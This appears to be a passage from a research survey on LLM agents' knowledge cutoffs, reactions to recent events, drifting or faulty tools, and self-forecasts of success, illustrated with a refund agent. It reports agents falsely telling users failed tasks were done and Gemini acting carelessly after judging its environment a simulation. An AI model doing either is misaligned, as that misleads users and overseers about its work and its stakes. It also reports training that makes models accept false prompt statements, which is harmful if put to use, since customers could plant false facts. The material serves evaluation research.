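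GPT-5 was much better at recognising where its knowledge ended than at recognising gaps before that point. Its accuracy and its claims to knowledge both dropped for facts from after the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. It denied knowing any of the controlled facts from after that quarter. It also denied knowing 46% of the earlier ones, but got 75% of those right. An agent like this would recognise that the amended consumer code is too recent for it, but it would also send the clerk many older matters that it could have settled.

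Llama-3.3-70B made the more dangerous mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge up to early 2023, seven quarters later. Meta, its developer, states an even later cutoff of December 2023. Using a different threshold to define the end of knowledge still gave a gap of six or seven quarters for Llama, but widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, so the GPT-4o result is much less certain.

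Qian and colleagues also asked models to predict each fact as if it were the end of the month before. This instruction cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. For example, when told to answer as of 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then chose the correct price, to the cent, from four options as its prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often with the date than without it, 46% against 37%, and its accuracy also hardly changed.

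The instruction asked the model to answer as it would have on that date, and someone playing that role would deny knowing the future, so the denials are not clear evidence of poor self-knowledge. But the facts still shaped the answers, and an investor who tested GPT-5 on past data this way would mistake its memory for forecasting skill. The test also moves the date backwards, whereas a deployed agent must handle dates later than its training.

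### Measuring a cutoff from outside

A developer's stated cutoff describes the training data, but a model may have learned little from the last months of that data. Pęzik and colleagues estimate where a model's knowledge ends by asking it 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose facts that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. They instruct the model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, and another model scores each response from 0 to 2 against a reference answer.

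A program then looks for dates at which the scores suddenly drop. It divides the series into segments, choosing the divisions that minimise the total spread of scores within segments plus a penalty for each division. Suppose six questions in date order score 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. As one segment, they average 1 and their squared deviations add up to 6. Splitting them into two segments of three reduces the deviations to zero, so the program divides the series if the penalty is below 6. It can divide a series more than once, so it can find several drops in one model's scores, which may reflect separate stages of training.

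| Model | Cutoff the model gives | Cutoff the developer gives | Measured drops | "Don't know" and similar replies after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Apr 2024 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Sept 2021 | July 2024 | Sept 2023 | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 | 96% |
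| Gemma 3 4B | Nov 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

Several models place their training cutoff too early. GPT-OSS 120B is off by about two years, and the date it gives matches the cutoff OpenAI states for GPT-3.5, a much older model. It may well be repeating a date from text by or about its predecessors rather than estimating its own cutoff.

The cutoff date a model gives is also a poor guide to whether it will decline questions about later events. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a date eight months before its last measured drop and declined nearly all such questions. Llama-3.3-70B gave a date later than either of its drops but declined just as often. Gemma 3 4B mostly kept answering. The prompt allowed models to say they didn't know, so they would probably decline less often in ordinary use. Refusals can also distort the measurement, since a developer can train a model to decline questions about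 recent events even when it knows the answers.

A model's knowledge also ends at different dates for different kinds of fact. Llama-3.3-70B scored well on news up to February 2023, long after its accuracy on FinDendro's monthly figures had fallen to chance. It stopped claiming to know those figures at about the date when its knowledge of the news first dropped. One explanation is that Llama's claims depend on the general age of its training data rather than on whether it retained a particular figure. The shop would therefore learn more by testing its agent on dated changes to consumer law than from any general estimate of when the model's knowledge ends.

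### Later events dismissed as false

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, Andrej Karpathy tried the model and told it that the year was 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, and according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it had no internet connection at first. It rejected his attempts to prove the date and accused him of trickery. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock".

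Stating the date in the system prompt did not solve the problem. A blog post from the same week, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes using the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The model could repeat and use that date, but in its reasoning it treated the date as part of a fictional scenario. It also reasoned that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, did not exist.

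Access to search did not always end the doubts either. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War, and it gave the right name, although in its reasoning it had treated the search results as satire or an alternate reality. When the user asked about the most surprising events of 2026, the model considered whether its clock was wrong, whether the user wanted predictions, and whether someone was testing it. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the doubts mostly just wasted time. They could do more harm in an agent. In some behavioural tests, Gemini took undesired actions after reasoning that its environment was a simulation without consequences. An agent handling a shop's refund claims might pay them carelessly if it thought they were part of an exercise.

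As a workaround, Google's *Prompt design strategies* now advises developers to remind Gemini 3 Flash in the system instructions that it is 2026 and that its knowledge ends in January 2025. This gives the model both dates it needs for the inference, but as the newsletter shows, a model can be given a date and still treat it as fiction.

Other chatbots have made the same kind of mistake as Gemini. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen," and the search service Perplexity attributed the reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question properly. The ChatGPT model that WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so it had no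 basis for denying an event in 2026 and could only have said that it had no record of one.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) found that two days later ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so CJR attributes the earlier failure to the decision about when to search. Marcus, who got correct answers within hours, suspects that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. On either account, the model could not reliably tell when it needed to search. This would matter to the shop, because access to the current consumer code helps only if the agent checks it instead of answering from memory.

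### When doubt is reasonable

A model without tools has some reason to treat descriptions of an unfamiliar present as false. Its training data contain no genuine reports from after the cutoff, so nearly every text in them that describes a later date is fiction, a forecast or a mistake. Assuming that later-dated documents are not real would almost always be right in training but usually wrong in use, because most of the later-dated documents that people supply are genuine. Some suspicion remains sensible, since users do try to trick models and developers do test them with invented scenarios.

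Bayes' rule shows how search can settle the matter when a user can't:

odds that the text is real, after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if fake)

Suppose a customer pastes in the amended consumer code, and the agent starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the text is real. A forger could paste in an equally convincing text, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds hardly move. The agent then finds the text on the official website. If it would find it there 90% of the time when the amendment is real and 0.1% of the time when it is fake, the likelihood ratio is 900. The odds rise to about 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Gemini could therefore have been reasoning consistently from bad starting odds when it refused to accept Karpathy's proofs. Those odds were bad because a model trained on data through 2024 can't be talking to anyone before those data existed.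 There was far less reason to doubt the date than to doubt a surprising event such as the capture of a president.

A model that reasonably doubts an event should behave differently from one that is mistaken about it. The doubting model would say that it can't confirm the event, but wouldn't deny it. It would use a search tool if it had one and change its answer when independent sources agreed. It would also doubt invented events more than real ones, which an experimenter can only check by presenting both.

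Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked four models from 2026 whether news passages were fabricated. The passages were a mix of genuine news from after the models' training and reports invented by another model. The models saw each passage on its own, together with the date.

| Model | Invented passages called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
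| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |

Together, the four models wrongly flagged 46% of the genuine news passages as invented. Recent models thus still reject many true events when someone raises the possibility of fabrication. If one passage in a thousand were invented, only about one in 470 of the passages they flagged would actually be invented.

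Zhang and Stadie say that this is not detection, but the models could tell fabricated passages from real ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time, against 20% by chance. If they did this by choosing the passage with the highest suspicion score, that score would have an AUROC of at least 0.94. The main problem would then be the threshold, which was far too low for a world where most news is real. The models may also have recognised the style of machine-written articles, in which case they would do worse on fabrications written by people.

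These doubts almost disappeared when three of the models used the passages to make forecasts, without being asked about fabrication. The models gave the invented event as their reason for 95% of the forecasts based on a single search, and questioned it in their written reasoning for only 6%. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, likewise found chatbots repeating false claims about recent events, even after it had published articles about them. A refund agent might therefore accept a forged amendment unless its instructions warn of forged documents, in which case it might reject a genuine one.

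Developers can train a model to be more trusting, but this does not make it better at telling true from false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models treat statements in a marked part of the prompt as true. After training, the models accepted 74–100% of a set of false statements from public datasets, and stated them without attributing them to the prompt. The shop's engineers could put the amended code in that part of the prompt so that the model would treat it as true, but if customers could write there too, they could make the model accept a false refund period.

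## New, altered and faulty tools

The refund agent can query its order database only through a tool, which is described to it in text. The text gives the tool's name, a sentence or two about what the tool does, and a schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts and the type of each. To look up an order, the agent writes the tool's name and fills in the parameters. The result comes back as more text, which the agent has to interpret. If the result contains "total: 45", the agent needs the description, the documentation or earlier calls to know that this means 45 dollars including shipping.

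A contractor who replaces the database can therefore change the tool in ways that leave very different amounts of evidence:

| Change | Evidence in the agent's input |
|---|---|
| The lookup tool no longer exists | An error message |
| The "customer" parameter is now called "buyer" | The new name in the schema, and perhaps an error |
| Priority 1 used to be the most urgent and is now the least | A line in the documentation, which conflicts with the agent's earlier calls |
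| The tool returns the total of the wrong order | A value that may clash with something else in the conversation |
| The tool returns cents instead of dollars | Possibly nothing |

### Errors and wrong values

Agents nearly always react to an explicit error, but much less often to a wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares, to six models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, each with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1). Most of the 1,920 trials contained one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a rejected parameter name, or a wrong value in the right format. The wrong values included numbers shifted by 20 to 60% and lists with an item missing. Another language model, which did not know whether a trial contained a fault, judged from what the agent wrote next whether the agent had treated the result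 as a problem. Its judgement matched a human's in 86% of a sample.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of 374 trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of 306 trials in which the call had worked properly. For a yes-or-no signal like this,

AUROC = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2,

which gives 0.82 for explicit errors and only 0.66 for wrong values. The true figures may be higher, since an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

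Telling the two Claude versions to check each result made no difference, as they flagged 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. In the earlier *Tools Fail (2024)*, a short warning helped models spot wrong outputs, but as Kraishan points out, those models were judging a single output rather than carrying out a longer task. Reasoning did not help either. The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they changed their next action more often, and they recovered from faults about equally well.

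*AgentCheck (2026)* reports a similar gap. Its five agent configurations passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but 48% of the tests in which a tool returned bad data.

### Renamed parameters and extra tools

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, studied changes to the text around a tool that don't affect what the tool does. They added out-of-date examples to descriptions, renamed parameters, and added tools with similar descriptions. They tested their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 dialogues and 200 shorter requests.

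On the dialogues, all three changes together lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 71.3%. Adding one similar tool lowered it by 4.7 points by itself, compared with 1.3 for the outdated examples and 0.7 for the new parameter names. A shop that keeps adding tools to its agent may therefore reduce the agent's accuracy more than one that renames a few fields.

They then added a repair layer. A validator, an ordinary program, checks whether each call names an available tool and has the required parameters in the right structure. If a call fails, the model gets a list of the errors and one chance to correct it. If the call names no tool, the model first has to choose one. In the main runs, the repair layer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the dialogues and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the requests, and it broke no call that had been right. About a third of the gain came from fixing calls that the model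 had got wrong even before the changes. Running the model again without the list of errors achieved only 72.7% and 61.0%, so the list made the difference.

The changes caused 67 new failures, and the validator could detect 65 of them. A program with no knowledge of refunds could detect the malformed calls, so the model did not need to recognise that its tools had changed. Checks like this should run outside the model, where they don't depend on its confidence or attention.

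However, a validator checks only the form of a call. It passed 22 of the 85 wrong calls on the dialogues and 11 of the 84 on the requests, counting calls that the model would have got wrong anyway. The study also deliberately left out changes of meaning, which a validator is least able to detect. The repairs did not work for every model. Llama-4-Scout often failed to name a tool, and the repair layer recovered only one of its 11 new failures. GPT-4o mini lost only 2.5 points to the changes, so there was little to repair.

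### Old habits

An agent that has used a tool before may ignore a plainly visible change to it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a small calendar, task-list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without telling them and gave them a similar task. In one case, the calendar's "attendees" field became "guests". The calendar still accepted calls that used the old name, but it ignored the field and stored an event without participants.

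When the documentation was complete, agents with no earlier task succeeded 88–100% of the time. Agents that had learned the old version of the tool succeeded 26–49% of the time, reaching 49% when their tool definition listed the new field or values. At most 6% of these agents searched the documentation before their first attempt. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

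The agents' success rate after a change fell as they gained experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. They treated a good track record as a reason not to look for changes.

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies:

- A notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%.
- An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation lowered it to 29%, because agents followed the instruction in the earlier task but not in the later one. The same instruction placed next to the request raised success to 99%.
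- When the documentation gave only a number's range and not its meaning, even the well-placed instruction had almost no effect (25%, against 23% without it).
- An instruction to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, at more than twice the usual number of model calls.

Reading back worked because the services displayed the stored values as words, such as "Highest" or "Tuesday". If they had returned only the number 1, the agent would have compared it with the 1 it had sent and found nothing wrong.

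Many commercial services also accept faulty calls without returning an error. *SilentProbe (2026)*, cited by Xu and colleagues, tested such services and found that breaking a rule produced no error for 44 of the 61 rules stated only in prose, but for none of the 111 that a machine could check. A service may also ignore a search filter and return a longer, plausible list. A tool's developer can make some changes more visible by stating a field's meaning in the schema, for example by naming the field "amount_in_cents".

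### Plausible values from shop tools

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten recent models on a task close to the refund agent's. They took 167 points in real e-commerce workflows and made three versions of each: one in which a tool had returned the right value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an error. A wrong value might, for instance, label a customer who mostly watches local football as interested in blockchain. The models then continued the workflow from that point.

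They succeeded 72–83% of the time with the right value, 51–56% with an error instead of a value, and 28–40% with a wrong value. A wrong value therefore hurt their performance more than no value. They noticed the wrong value and did something about it in only 21–34% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, at 34%. These rates are lower than Kraishan's 58.8%, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues required the agent to act as well as comment, and chose plausible wrong values.

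Calling the original tool again would have returned a clean result, but agents did so in only 147 runs, roughly 9% of the total. When they noticed the problem, agents succeeded in 66% of runs with a repeat call and 39% of runs without one. Zhang and colleagues also told three models to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their final answers improved only slightly, and those of Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve.

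Programs can check results as well as calls. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, automatically derived rules from earlier correct results, for example that a price is always positive or that one amount is always a fixed function of another. The rules caught about 80% of silent faults in one set of difficult tasks, with false alarms on 1.4% of correct results. They caught about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. In one of these runs, they caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and dates, but only 6 of 27 hidden inside plausible text.

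When a rule failed, the monitor added a warning to the result, which raised the completion rate of four models on the difficult tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a follow-up, the warning helped only if it listed other tools the agent could try, so improving detection alone may not be enough.

### Repairs that pass their checks

A change can also affect the code around a tool, and developers may ask a model to repair that code. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 such tasks, built from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. Some of the changes produce no error. For example, a newer version of Python adds decimals more accurately, so its totals may no longer match those in a stored ledger.

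For each task, the researchers ran every repair that could be built from a menu of code fragments and used hidden tests to identify the wrong ones. A check on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding a single input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%. Typical inputs often don't exercise the changed behaviour. For example, if a new version rounds cents differently, a test on whole-dollar refunds will pass however the repair handles cents.

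These percentages depend on the menu, and they don't measure how often models make mistakes. The table shows how many of each model's wrong repairs passed the check, out of 456 attempts per column.

| Repairing model | Typical inputs only | With the extra input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 24 |

The models also saw the extra input, so some of the improvement comes from better repairs and some from a stricter check. When the models wrote whole programs without seeing the extra input, adding it to the check cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna. The estimate for GPT-5.6-luna is rough because it wrote only 23 wrong programs that ran cleanly, but a stronger model's rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

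A model can help to write the tests. Given the release note, the requirements and one typical example, GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three test inputs per task, which together missed only 7.0% of the wrong repairs on the original menu. It was worse at judging which of its tests to trust. When Chen and colleagues kept only the inputs for which it classified the old output as still correct, the tests missed 15.7% of the wrong repairs, because the model had rejected many of the inputs that revealed the change. The correct outputs came from running the old program on the old software, not from the model.

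### A change that leaves no trace

Suppose a customer writes that an order arrived damaged. The agent uses a payment tool to look up how much the customer paid, and the tool returns 1950. The tool returned amounts in dollars until last night, when its developer switched it to cents without updating its description. The shop sells socks for $19.50 and coats for $1,950, and the customer hasn't said which they bought.

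The order would be for a coat if the tool still returned dollars, but it now returns cents, so the order is for socks. The agent's input is identical in both cases. A network computes its activations from its input, so these are identical too, and any randomness in its output doesn't depend on the unit. So no probe, stated confidence or introspection can tell the two cases apart. If the agent expresses doubt 5% of the time about the socks, it also does so 5% of the time about the coat, and the AUROC between them is 0.5. Better training can change how often the agent expresses doubt, but only by the same amount in both cases.

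Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their test for a similar reason, since an agent can't recognise them without evidence from another time. *SSCBench (2026)* points out that later tool calls may contradict a false value before it does damage, only afterwards, or never. Missing a fault is therefore a failure of recognition only if the agent had, or could have obtained, evidence of it.

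The refund agent could obtain evidence in three ways.

The agent can test the tool by looking up an order that it knows cost $45. If the tool returns 4500, the unit has changed. Looking up order 3121 again would not reveal this, because the tool would return the same 1950. Repeat calls worked for Zhang and colleagues because the fault affected only one result.

A second source, such as the order database, may list order 3121 as socks at $19.50. But if the database copies its totals from the payment tool, it will contain the same mistake.

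A model can check whether a tool has switched from dollars to cents by comparing how plausible its results are in each unit. Suppose one order in 50 costs about $19.50 and one in 1,000 costs about $1,950. A result of 1950 is then 20 times as likely if the tool returns cents. If the odds of a change were 1 to 999 beforehand, they rise to 20 to 999, or about 2%. Two more results that each favour cents by the same factor would raise the odds to 8,000 to 999, or about 89%. Several results together can reveal a change that one alone would not. However, a genuine $1,950 order would raise the odds just as much, and if the two prices were equally common, the result would not help distinguish dollars from cents.

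Automatic rules like those of Panthi and Abdelfattah would catch this change only if one of them happened to depend on the unit. A rule that prices are positive still holds in cents, as does a rule that tax is 20% of the price. A rule that the total is the price plus $5 for shipping would fail, because the difference would now be 500.

### When to pay for a check

Let q be the probability that the tool has changed, d the probability that a check would reveal it, D the loss this would prevent, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

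q × d × D > k.

Refunding $1,950 for a $19.50 pair of socks loses $1,930.50. If q is one in 1,000 and the check is reliable, checking saves an average of $1.93. That justifies a database lookup costing a cent, but not five dollars of the clerk's time. If the agent learns that a contractor has just replaced the payment system, q might rise to one in ten, and asking the clerk would then be worthwhile whenever a mistake could lose more than $50.

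Xu and colleagues' data allow a similar estimate of when reading back every result is worthwhile. With complete documentation, reading back prevented about 45 failures per 100 tasks after a change, and used about 3.6 more model calls per task than agents with up-to-date experience needed. If q is the share of tasks that involve a changed tool, reading back saves money when a failure costs more than 3.6/(0.45q), or 8/q, model calls. If one task in 100 involves a changed tool, the threshold is 800 calls, or 80 cents at a tenth of a cent per call. The true threshold is probably lower, because reading back should take fewer extra calls when the tool is unchanged and there is nothing to correct.

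False alarms are another drawback. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their monitor on tasks without faults. Among the tasks where it gave false warnings, five succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. On their central estimates, the monitor never did more harm than good, but on their most pessimistic estimates, it helped only if at least 32% of tasks contained a fault.

The agent can't use these rules to decide when to look for a change that leaves no trace, because nothing in a claim would ever raise its estimate of q. The shop has to schedule the test calls in advance. Suppose the tool changes λ times a day on average, the agent handles n claims a day, each claim loses D after a change, and a test costs k. With a test every T days, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so the daily cost is

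λ × n × D × T/2 + k/T.

This is lowest when T = √(2k / (λnD)). With one change every 1,000 days, 100 claims a day, a loss of $20 per claim and a $1 test, the best interval is one day. If the shop handled four times as many claims, the best interval would be half a day.

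## Forecasting success on a task

Testing the payment tool once a day covers only one step of the refund agent's work. A claim may take ten steps, such as finding the order, reading the returns policy and working out the amount. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any error spoils the claim, it correctly settles 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of claims. At 95% per step, it settles only 60%. The agent can therefore be reliable at each step and still fail often, and a small error in estimating its accuracy per step leads to a large error in forecasting its success on the whole claim.

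The shop could ask for a forecast before the agent starts, and send the claim straight to the clerk if the agent is likely to fail. It could also ask during the work, to save the remaining effort, or afterwards, to stop a wrong refund. Later forecasts ought to be better because they can use everything that was available earlier, plus the work done since. Most experiments use programming tasks, where hidden tests determine whether an attempt succeeded.

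### Before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave 1,140 short Python tasks to GPT, Claude and Llama models. They asked each model for the probability that it would solve each task, and separately asked it to solve the task. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting.

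Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at making this distinction. The Claude family was an exception. Its more capable models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, though most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several GPT and Llama models.

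How overconfident a model looks also depends on how hard the tasks are. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate in advance their chance of success on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. In that study, one copy of a model read the code without running it and estimated the chance that another copy would succeed. This method applies to whole tasks the kind of estimate that Kadavath and colleagues trained for single answers, called P(IK).

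| Model | Easier tasks: predicted | Easier tasks: actual | Harder tasks: predicted | Harder tasks: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on the harder tasks) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

Gemini was more confident on the harder tasks, and Claude's estimated success rate fell by about 13 points while its actual rate fell by 54. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and tools, but the forecasts barely reflected the increase in difficulty. A refund agent that forecast this way would keep predicting success at about the old rate after the hearing aids arrived.

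Another possible reason for GPT-5.2's low estimate on the easier tasks is that it wasn't told which tools it would have. Fradkin and Krishnan asked only whether it could complete each task "in one attempt". The actual success rates come from runs in which the model could execute code, see the results and revise its work. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 74% of the time under those conditions, but only 48% of the time when it had to write each solution without running anything, even with a second try.

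Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate and its usual confidence. The average estimate rose from 73% to 81%, close to the actual success rate of 79%. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), improved from 0.184 to 0.169 (lower is better). But forecasting the overall success rate of 79% for every task would score 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166. The models therefore seem to have learned mainly their average success rate from the summary. A shop would have no such summary for its first hearing-aid claims.

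### Nine contracts

After a change of context, an agent's failures may be the first sign that the work is beyond its competence. To test whether models learn from such failures, Barkan and colleagues offered them nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. The researchers kept the earlier contracts and results in the model's input and told it that a past failure was a sign of overconfidence.

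The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. (They adjusted the selection for two models released later.) Nine contracts that are each solvable or unsolvable can come in 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and each model worked through all of them. Exactly half of the contracts at each position were therefore solvable. If a model accepts a share h of the solvable contracts and a share f of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract in dollars is

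(h − f) / 2.

A model earns nothing by accepting every contract, declining every contract or declining at random. It can earn at most 50 cents per contract. The refund agent gained four points by stopping in the new context, but here a model can profit only by recognising which tasks it will fail.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Several other models also became much more profitable, especially GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models.

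Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it got no better at ranking the tasks. Its profit rose because it became more selective. A model that gives a 90% chance of success to every task it can solve and 80% to every task it can't has an AUROC of 1, but it earns nothing if it accepts every contract it rates above 50%. If a few failures lead it to accept only contracts it rates above 85%, it earns the full 50 cents. A refund agent that discriminates reasonably well could likewise adapt to a new context after a handful of failures, if someone tells it which claims it got wrong.

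The contracts probably make forecasting success look easier than it is. The original models had either all solved or all failed each task, so an able reader could probably have told many of the solved tasks from the failed ones by how hard they looked. The experiment leaves out tasks that only some models can do, where a model would need to know something particular about itself to forecast its success.

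All models remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% even on the ninth contract. That alone does not show that they failed to learn. Suppose a model starts at 90% and holds that belief as firmly as if it had succeeded on nine of ten earlier tasks. After four more successes and four failures, it should estimate 13/18, or 72%. GPT-4.1's nearly constant estimates are harder to justify.

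Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices were consistent with the models' own estimates of success. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for the cutoff in these estimates that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and nearly all choices fell on the correct side of it. They conclude that the models chose roughly rationally, given estimates that were too high.

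They also conclude that the models were averse to risk, because someone who only wants to maximise profit would accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%, and the models' thresholds were higher. By the rule L/(1 + L), a threshold of 80%, for example, would mean treating a lost dollar as four times as important as a gained one. But a model might also use a threshold of 80% because it partly corrects for its inflated estimates. If it succeeds on only half the tasks it rates at 80%, contracts with that rating break even, and 80% is the right threshold even without risk aversion. The agreement between estimates and choices is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision and may have made the two consistent.

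### During the attempt

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults, and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed. The forecasts mostly did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail. Most OpenAI models got better at telling these tasks apart as they progressed, but only four of the ten models were significantly better at it at the end than after the first call. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned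 before answering forecast no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They had a separate copy of the model read the record of an attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of success fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, while the actual success rate was 27%. It looked fairly well calibrated halfway through only because its average was falling past the actual rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and its confidence dropped slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence also fell, without the model getting better at distinguishing successes from failures. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but this estimate is imprecise because Gemini solved only 22 tasks.

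The difference in direction may come from who makes the forecast. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. The models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment assessed their own work, whereas the copies in the other study read someone else's unfinished work. The models and tasks also differed, so neither study can settle whether this explains the difference.

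A forecast made during the work can reflect whether the agent usually fails this task or whether this attempt is going wrong. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated the two by having a 7-billion-parameter model attempt the same simulated household tasks several times. Before any training in forecasting, the model's confidence over the first three steps had an AUROC of 0.83 for distinguishing tasks it tended to solve from those it tended to fail, but only 0.61 for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. The refund agent might likewise recognise that hearing-aid claims are hard without noticing when it has made a mistake on one.

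Failed attempts also tend to run longer. In recorded attempts at these household tasks, a predictor using only the number of steps and the output length had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the untrained model's stated confidence. Much of that advantage comes from late steps, which belong mostly to failing attempts, so it would not help the shop decide early. But the shop could still easily add a program that flags unusually long claims, alongside anything the agent reports about itself.

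The model's activations may also contain more information than its output. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared the two for three models in three environments, and a method based on activations predicted success best in all nine combinations.

### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also showed a copy of each model the finished code change and asked how likely it was to be correct. In a variant, they told the copy to look for bugs before estimating. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROCs in brackets.

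| Model | Actual success | In advance | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better in advance than in an ordinary review, although the reviewers had strictly more information. The difference could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex overlap, at 0.50 to 0.75 in advance and 0.46 to 0.70 on review.

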